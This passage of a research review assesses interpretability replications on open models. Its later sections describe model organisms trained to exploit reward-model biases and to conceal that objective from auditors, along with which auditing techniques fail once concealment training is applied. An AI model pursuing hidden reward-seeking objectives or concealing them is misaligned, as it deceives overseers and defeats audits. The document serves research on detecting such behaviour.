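The researchers also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally got better replacement scores than single-layer ones. The difference was not dramatic, which is reassuring for outsiders who depend on Gemma Scope's single-layer transcoders. In another test, the researchers trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The gap between the predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score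 fell from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning the features explained slightly less of the output. In many graphs, error nodes were still too common for the researchers to trace the important steps.

### Addition as a lookup table or a helix

The most serious qualification concerns addition. For "36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Haiku. One estimated the sum as near 92, and the other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it were adding two numbers ending in 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described carrying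 the 1.

A month earlier Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had described something different in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number a as a point on a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix that places the helix in activation space. Each period T works like a clock face with T hours. On the face with ten hours, 36 is at 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, or 5, which is the last digit of the sum, 95. On the face with 100 hours, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, or 95.

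Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing GPT-J's activations with values from the fitted helix. Restoring the full activation for the first number raised the model's score for the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix alone raised it by 7.21, and a standard compression of the activation by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. But they couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, and the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other models. They said a model might use this method alongside others.

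The joint replication explains why attribution graphs might miss a helix. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a shape into pieces. Suppose a model arranges the ten digits in a circle, like numbers on a clock face. Ten features, one per digit, would represent every digit perfectly and very sparsely, but they would look like a table and wouldn't show that 9 sits next to 0. The graphs also trace one prompt at a time, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix by comparing activations across many numbers.

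The lookup tables can't all be artifacts, though. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature's input is an amount for the first number plus an amount for the second, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature active for both 1+4 and 2+3, which equal 5, would therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which equal 4 and 6. This means no single feature can go straight from two numbers to their sum, and there must be some intermediate step. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in the same three open models in 2024, without using transcoders, and also found a collection of rough rules.

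Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, since their features show high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. They also found important features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, that don't fit the helix. Evidence from open models supports the claim that Haiku adds by combining separate calculations, but the lookup tables may be partly a product of the tool. A direct test would use both methods on one model, and Llama 3.1 8B would be a good choice because it has a fitted helix and Llama Scope's transcoders.

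### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the reply to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations with a user. Features for known people and topics suppress them, which is why Haiku answers the same question about Michael Jordan. The researchers think errors can happen when a name is familiar but the facts aren't. For example, Haiku wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper while the features for known names were weakly active. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

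Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in open models four months earlier. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched Gemma Scope's SAEs for features that were active on one group and not the other, for all four types of entity. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. The unknown-entity features were more active, as expected, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

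They also steered the chat-tuned models. The table compares their main results on Gemma 2 2B with Anthropic's on Haiku.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen features for unknown names | Almost 100% refusals on questions about unknown entities, and a refusal about a well-known basketball player | Not enough to cause a refusal about Michael Jordan |
| Strengthen features for known names | Slightly fewer refusals, and an invented answer about a made-up player | A seemingly random sport for Michael Batkin |
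| Remove or suppress features | Far fewer refusals after removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights | Signs of uncertainty about Jordan after suppressing the "known answer" features |

Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering with steering on ten random features, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. They also found that the unknown-entity feature makes later attention heads attend less to the name, so fewer facts reach the end of the prompt. Anthropic's method wouldn't detect this, because it holds attention fixed in both the graph and the interventions. This may be partly why strengthening Haiku's features for unknown names wasn't enough. The Fudan group's attention extension could help test this.

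Both studies found that models have features for what they recognise and that these features affect whether a model answers, which confirms that part of the claim. The new part of Anthropic's account is that refusal is the default until a familiar name suppresses it. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this, and it remains untested on open models.

### Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in 2026

Newer work has applied the method to larger models and other kinds of input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. It describes new transcoders for the model and attribution graphs for individual prompts. Experts still derived the final circuits from the graphs, so the results depend on their judgement, as Anthropic's did.

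*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) repeats, on three models, a 2025 study by Park and colleagues of "temporal heads", attention heads that help a model recall facts that change over time. The method scores whole components, such as heads and MLPs, without using features. It found three such heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 0, 2 and 7, and none in Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.2 1B. As with Dotsinski and colleagues' search for heads in Llama, the lack of heads in those two models could be due to the models or the method. In Gemma, the MLP in layer 14 mattered both for facts that change and for facts that don't, but the method couldn't show what that MLP contributes, which transcoder features are meant to reveal.

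If small open models differ this much, one Gemma graph is limited evidence about how Haiku works. The joint replication lists no tests of Haiku's medical, refusal or jailbreak circuits, and the addition result is disputed. The verdict on Anthropic's Haiku claims as a group is "qualified". The Dallas example is the best supported of them.

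## Whether models plan the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku often has candidate rhyme words ready before it starts a line of poetry, and chooses the earlier words to lead up to one of them. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. The difference matters beyond poetry because a model that works toward a goal it hasn't written down is harder to supervise by reading its output. Since August 2025, at least six papers have tested open models for the same behaviour, and their conclusions appear to contradict each other.

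### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise.

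When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison.

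They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of its usual line about a peaceful night. It is less clear how often Haiku picks a word in advance by itself, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggested that their dictionary might lack features for some words, or that Haiku might not always plan.

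The finding combines four claims: information about the rhyme is present before the line begins, it is located at the line break, it determines the last word, and it influences the words before that. Most of the open-model papers test only some of these claims.

### Encoding a rhyme and using it

A model's activations can contain information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although printing the sequence takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore don't accept a successful probe as evidence that a model plans.

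In *Where's the Plan?*, a Stanford workshop paper, Ma and Rui (2026) measured whether models encode an upcoming rhyme and whether they use that encoding. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen3 (0.6B to 32B), Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) and Llama 3 (1B to 70B) families. They had the models complete couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break or at later tokens. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away, probes at the line break did far better. The advantage of line-break probes over probes at the next token grew with model size in Gemma 3, from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clear only in the largest models.

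Ma and Rui then used activation patching to see whether the models relied on this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activation at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". One patched model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of second lines that took on the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the activation in every layer.

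| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten smaller models, the figure for the line break was 0 to 7 percent. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B therefore encode the rhyme at the line break but don't use it from there. Ma and Rui suggest this could happen if the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word, because it would then pick up information about the rhyme whether or not any later step uses it.

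Gemma 3 27B was the only exception. In early layers, changing the activation at the last word changed the rhyme, but from about layer 30 only changing the activation at the line break did. Ma and Rui traced this transfer of rhyme information to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the route from the last word through these heads to the line break produced the other rhyme in 57 percent of lines. Replacing the line break's whole activation at the best single layer did so in 63 percent. Patching through random sets of heads never produced the other rhyme.

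Ma and Rui acknowledge that Gemma might use the rhyme at the line break only when a researcher has inserted it there. The timing of the transfer makes this less likely, because changing the last word after layer 30 should still have had an effect if Gemma were still taking the rhyme from it. The small sample is a bigger weakness. They used five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, and at the best layer the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

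### Steering the word that needs a rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Two of the four authors, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda, work at Google DeepMind.

Their method needs no feature dictionary. With help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they wrote sets of first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". To steer a model from one family to another, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. The model then wrote the second line. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and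 token where this worked best. Given a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models reached the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and the exceptions were those that rhymed worst without steering.

Steering worked at the last word in every model. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results, which showed an effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and none in Qwen3 32B, a model both teams tested. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2.

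The teams disagree about how to interpret the effect of steering at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Steering "wing" toward "-ight" may just make the model behave as though the first line had ended in "light". A model that improvised the second line and looked back for the rhyme only at the end would then also finish with an "-ight" word. A change of rhyme is therefore compatible with both planning and improvisation. The two differ in whether the rhyme influences the earlier words of the second line.

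### Whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested whether the words before the rhyme lead to it. They took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and deleted its last word and the whole first line. The model then had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that it came from a poem. If it supplied a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, the words before it must have been leading to that rhyme. All 23 models did so. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one.

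Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B. They count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Ameisen works at Anthropic, so the paper isn't a fully independent check.

Hanna and Ameisen found evidence of planning in Qwen3 models over very short stretches of text. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". Qwen3 14B got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always said "a". When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero, the model chose "an" less often. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, it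 chose "an" much more often. Multiplying random features didn't help.

The results were weaker for rhyming couplets, which need a longer plan. The attribution graphs suggested that Qwen3 wrote the start of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that activate when a line of verse is almost over made the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases. This counts as forward planning under their definition, but it is ambiguous in the same way as steering at the last word.

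They checked for backward planning by removing the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then steering the model toward the new rhyme again. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after it than after the original line. It was equally likely after either. Without steering, however, the models produced the original rhyme less often after the new lines, in about 60 percent of cases compared with nearly 100 percent after the original lines. But the sample contained only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, which inflates the second figure.

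These results differ from those of Maar and colleagues partly because the tests detect different degrees of planning. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, leaving the wording as the only clue, so a slight preference in it was enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme, which could hide a slight preference. They found "a lack of strong backward planning", not a total absence. In a minority of Qwen3 14B's couplets, they also found features that prepared short phrases, such as a "night" feature active before "in the night". Such phrases could explain some of the effect in the deletion test even if the model had not planned a whole line.

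Maar and colleagues found similar evidence in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next word mostly near the end of the second line. In four couplets, giving only these heads their steered activations reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 may therefore both bring in the rhyme only after writing much of the line.

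*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest criterion for planning. One feature must promote the exact future word, and suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between it and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. The team gave the carrot line to the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criterion. Those that promoted "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word, so the team concluded that Gemma had improvised.

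The same procedure did find planning when Gemma wrote code. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote the number, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket too early and fail the task. The procedure can therefore detect planning in at least some cases, which makes the negative result on the couplet more credible. However, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. If Gemma does the same, a criterion based on exact words could miss a plan for a sound. Nainani and colleagues also report only this one couplet in detail.

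### The replication on small models and its correction

In April 2026, results on small models seemed to conflict directly. Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Anthropic's planning site replicated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is his word for committing early to a decision that later layers don't correct. He used cross-layer transcoders, as Anthropic had, and found that steering worked at a single position. Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break in any of their small models.

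Jacopin's prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word, as in "And found a hidden passage", where Gemma would normally supply a word like "out". He suppressed features for "-out" words and injected one for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when he intervened at the final token of the prompt, not at the line break. By then the rest of the line was already written, so the model had nothing left to plan. In July 2026 Jacopin added a note to the paper saying that the effective position differs from Anthropic's and that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

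Jacopin (2026) tested this more thoroughly in a second paper in September, *Planning or Improvisation?*, using four open models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters and six transcoders. He first checked whether the single effective position was a sign of planning. Random features also had their largest effect at the final token, though a far smaller one, so the location mostly reflects where any intervention reaches the output most directly.

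He then cut the poems at the line break, so that the models had to write the entire last line, and steered at that point. On Gemma 2 2B with the same transcoder, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", but they typically kept the poem's own rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Across all four combinations of model and transcoder in this test, steering did not reliably increase the number of lines ending with the injected rhyme.

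Jacopin had found his features by looking for ones that promote particular words, so he might have missed the features that carry a plan. He therefore ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that did not rely on features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced one poem's activations at the line break with the other's, in every layer. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4 percent or more.

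The swapped activations did differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.925, so Gemma 2 2B encodes at the line break which word ended the third line, but it doesn't use that information to choose the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same pattern in larger models, using separate code and different poems.

### Definitions and verdicts

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
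| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for the rhyme word are active at the line break, and changing them there changes the ending and the words before it | Plans; features seen in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | An early feature for the exact word, whose suppression changes the next token, a later one and the ending | Improvises on the carrot couplet |
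| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering at the end of line one changes the rhyme, and the words in between make that rhyme more likely | All models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | A representation causes both the later word and a context that suits it | Larger models plan forward, with little backward planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Replacing the activation at a position moves the rhyme | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break |
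| Jacopin (September) | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | An intervention at the line break changes the rhyme of a line the model has yet to write | No sign of a plan at the line break |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning, as the results on Qwen3 32B show. Maar and colleagues conclude that the model plans, while Ma and Rui find no planning site at the line break. Both teams found that changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme and that changing the line break has almost no effect. Maar and colleagues count the first result as evidence of planning, but Ma and Rui were asking whether the plan moves to a new position before the next line begins.

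### What is still unsettled

Jacopin's later tests agree with Ma and Rui's about the line break, which resolves most of the conflict between their work and his April paper, but a smaller conflict remains. In Jacopin's April and September experiments with transcoder features, no position before the end of the prompt had a real effect on the rhyme, not even the last word of the third line. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 59 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's couplets by patching the equivalent word. The results probably differ because Jacopin's features push the model to write a particular word, whereas patching replaces the model's whole record of the word it has to rhyme with. If so, his feature experiments are weak evidence of where small models store the rhyme, and the patching test is more reliable. Jacopin could run the patching test on only one model, because Llama rhymed too rarely on the prompts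 the test required.

Model size doesn't explain why some models plan the rhyme at the line break. Jacopin suggests that this planning may begin somewhere between 2.6B parameters and the size of Haiku, which Anthropic hasn't published. But steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there has no effect in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. All the open models that plan there come from Google, and Ma and Rui don't settle whether architecture or training makes the difference. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with scale, but they studied only one model family, up to 14B.

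None of these six papers repeats Anthropic's full experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the open model most likely to resemble Haiku. That would mean looking for features for specific rhyme words at the line break, suppressing them there, and checking whether the middle of the line changes along with its end. Maar and colleagues came closest. When they steered at the line break of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, their measures of the words in between were comparable to those for steering at the last word. But they steered toward whole families of rhymes, while Anthropic claims that Haiku plans specific words. Outside researchers could now run the full experiment with Gemma Scope 2's transcoders.

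The verdict on the rhyme-planning claim is "qualified". Two outside teams, using different methods, found that Gemma 3 27B uses rhyme information at the line break before writing the next line. Capable models from other families don't use the line break this way. The evidence that the rhyme shapes the whole line is also weaker in open models than Anthropic's Haiku examples suggest.

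## Auditing a model with a hidden objective, and the open copy of it

A model that pursues an aim it doesn't disclose might do harm. It is hard to tell whether an audit would expose such an aim, because nobody knows whether an ordinary model has one. To avoid this problem, Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a closed model and had teams of researchers look for it, in a study published in March 2025. An open copy of the model followed in December.

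### Models with a planted flaw

In AI safety, a model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding it. They usually start from a finished model and fine-tune it in one of two ways. In transcript distillation, they train it on sample conversations in which an assistant shows the flaw. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train it on invented articles and reports that describe the flaw, and the model starts to show it. Published examples include a model that gives clues to a secret word and one with false beliefs about baking cakes.

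Researchers who build a model organism know what flaw they trained into it, so they can check an auditor's report against that knowledge. But a deliberately trained flaw may leave different traces from one that develops by accident in ordinary training, so a tool that finds the first may miss the second.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second AI, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models imitate human judgement imperfectly, so a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting their mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes 52 fictional mistakes of this kind, called biases. One is that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette.

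Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five as a test. The biases have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them all highly. When the model also exploited biases outside those 47, Anthropic concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. Anthropic also trained the model not to admit this objective.

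The people who had trained the model then gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three of the teams also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team got one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other things the model did for the same reason. The three teams with training data attributed the behaviour to reward-model biases and identified the 52 biases, while the fourth team failed.

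Among other approaches, the teams catalogued strange answers, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, and asked the model to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Success depended on finding the very small part of the training data that described the biases. A team that had found it could read the list there or ask the model about the biases directly.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One researcher working for 90 minutes gave the model sentences, including one about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active, and found one for reward-model biases. The training texts that most activated this feature led to the documents. Anthropic later used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The search found the documents equally well without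 looking inside the model, so the team's success does not show that the SAE extracted knowledge the model was withholding.

Anthropic still thinks the features add something, and gives the omelette as an example. Using the chocolate recipe as a search query returns more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model biases, and turning these on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. This is stronger evidence for features than the 90-minute success because it includes both a failed baseline and an intervention, but it covers only one kind of case. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, noted that a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains everything, and said its work didn't yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

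### Building the copy

Outsiders couldn't use the Haiku model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Samuel Marks and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the original study, also worked on the copy, and the write-up appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog.

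The group kept the order of the training stages and reused the synthetic documents from the original. In the second stage, it replaced supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), because open software for reinforcement learning is limited. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

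To decide which answers to prefer, the group sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them under instructions to maximize the reward model's score. A language model then judged each answer, and the score was

reward = number of biases that could apply to the answer and do appear in it

If the prompt asks for an omelette recipe, the biases toward chocolate and needless decimal places could both apply. An answer with chocolate and "3.0 eggs" would score 2, and an ordinary recipe would score 0. The group paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and discarded any example in which one of the five held-out biases applied or appeared. A final stage of training taught the model to conceal its objective.

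The release includes the model, the synthetic documents and the data for the later stages. Outsiders can also download checkpoints from after each stage, which they cannot do for Claude.

| | Original, on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open copy, on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Biases described in the documents | 52 | 52 |
| Biases trained, and held out | 47 and 5 | 46 and 5 (the write-up counts 51 at this stage) |
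| Second training stage | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Exploits held-out biases | Yes | Yes |
| Favours new biases described in the prompt if they belong to reward models | Yes, by a margin that grew 11 percentage points in training | Barely |
| Reveals the objective when writing the user's messages | 1.2% of samples | Near zero |
| Reveals the objective when continuing a text about an assistant | 11.4% of samples | Near zero |
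| SAE | Trained partly on the synthetic documents | Off the shelf, trained on the unmodified Llama |
| Blind auditing game | Three of four teams succeeded | None |

### Generalisation held, with a weak spot

The main evidence that a model has learned an objective, and not just a list of habits, is that it exploits held-out biases. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the copy on all five held-out biases, with 100 prompts for each, and found that DPO increased exploitation. They therefore reproduced this part of the original result on a different model with a different training method.

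When the group replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more but the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. The group thinks this happened because its filter probably missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't appear. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate those answers, and so to ignore the bias. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so it wouldn't teach this when both ignore the bias.

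A second test is stricter because it uses biases that can't have appeared in the model's training. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which said that reward models prefer, for instance, bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and measured how much more often the answer used bullet points than when the prompt attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Training widened this gap by 11 points in Haiku but only slightly in Llama, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

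An independent researcher later ran a similar experiment on the released model, with 2,250 answers. The model followed a stated preference 80.0 percent of the time when the prompt attributed it to reward models, 80.0 percent for peer reviewers and 78.4 percent for general readers. This is a weaker test than the news articles, since chat models usually follow any preference stated openly in a prompt, which leaves little room for the source to make a difference. But the result agrees with the one from the news articles. The copy has learned to exploit the biases in its documents, including those it never practised exploiting, but the evidence that it pursues high scores from reward models in general is weaker than it was for Haiku.

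### Two techniques that stopped working

Anthropic's model did not reveal its hidden objective when it answered as the assistant, but it sometimes did in other roles. In one technique, the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation. In another, they gave it the beginning of a text about an assistant that behaves strangely and had it supply the reason. Both techniques revealed the open copy's objective before the concealment stage, but their success rates were near zero afterwards.

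The group ran each technique 100 times, which isn't enough to settle the first comparison. If the copy revealed its objective as often as Haiku did when writing the user's messages, 1.2 percent of the time, 100 runs would still produce no revelations about 30 percent of the time (0.988¹⁰⁰). Luck is very unlikely to explain the second difference, because at a true rate of 11.4 percent, the probability of 100 failures in a row is below one in 100,000.

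Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that their concealment training was robust, and it does make the copy harder to audit. It also means the copy doesn't confirm the original finding about these techniques. Haiku and Llama differ in size, post-training and concealment training, so nobody can tell which difference closed the gap.

### One feature among the top twenty

Anthropic had trained the original SAE on the synthetic documents, so it could devote features to reward-model biases. A real auditor might not have that advantage. For the copy, the group used Goodfire's public SAE, trained on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire said that, to its knowledge, Llama was the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools. The company has since retired its online demo and API for the features.

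The researchers summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn over all the prompts in their DPO data, and inspected the top 20 features. One of them, feature 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, for example where it gave a country's population in parentheses, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents that describe the biases. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these different habits.

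The summary at the top of the write-up calls this feature "related to reinforcement learning". On ordinary conversations with the unmodified model, it was active mainly on chemistry terms and other technical content, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning would see a feature for science and technology and have no reason to suspect reward models. Unlike an auditor, the researchers knew what they were looking for and could check every feature against a list of biases. They reported only where the feature was active and didn't turn it off to see whether the chocolate disappeared, so they didn't reproduce the causal part of Anthropic's omelette result in the copy. They said they couldn't tell whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

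### What others found in the released checkpoints

Because the copy is public, other researchers have tested their own methods on it. The same independent researcher used the same public SAE to compare features on 3,573 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer hides the objective and the other admits it. Of about 65,000 features, 43 differed between the two kinds of answer after correction for multiple testing. One responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to answers that open by praising the question. Neither distinguished the two kinds in checkpoints from before the concealment stage.

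These features seem to track a style of evasion rather than deception. About half of the second feature's final difference was already present in the unmodified Llama model, which has no objective to hide, so the concealment stage strengthened Llama's existing response to polite deflection. The analysis didn't use steering or ablation, so it doesn't show that these features make the model hide anything.

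In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy state its own behaviour when asked. The auditing-game copy, which wasn't among the training models, named 16 of its 52 biases over 100 questions with the add-on and 2 without it. Even with the add-on, it never named the objective of maximizing reward-model scores, so a team relying on its answers in the original game would have found some of the biases but got their cause wrong.

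The copy's denials are also hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, asked the copy and the unmodified Llama 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training. It concludes that neither model reports on itself reliably, and that the copy may be unable to introspect on its objective. If so, a "no" from the copy isn't necessarily a lie. The copy readily described its objective before the concealment stage, but that doesn't establish what the finished model can report.

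### AuditBench

One model organism can't show which auditing tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56, each a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two kinds of training data (transcripts or synthetic documents) with two strengths of concealment training. Most of the team were Anthropic fellows or staff.

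The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, because human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. The agent chatted with a model, used one additional tool if it had one, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

Black-box tools use only a model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or change its activations. The best results came from black-box tools in which a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the agent to try.

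| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

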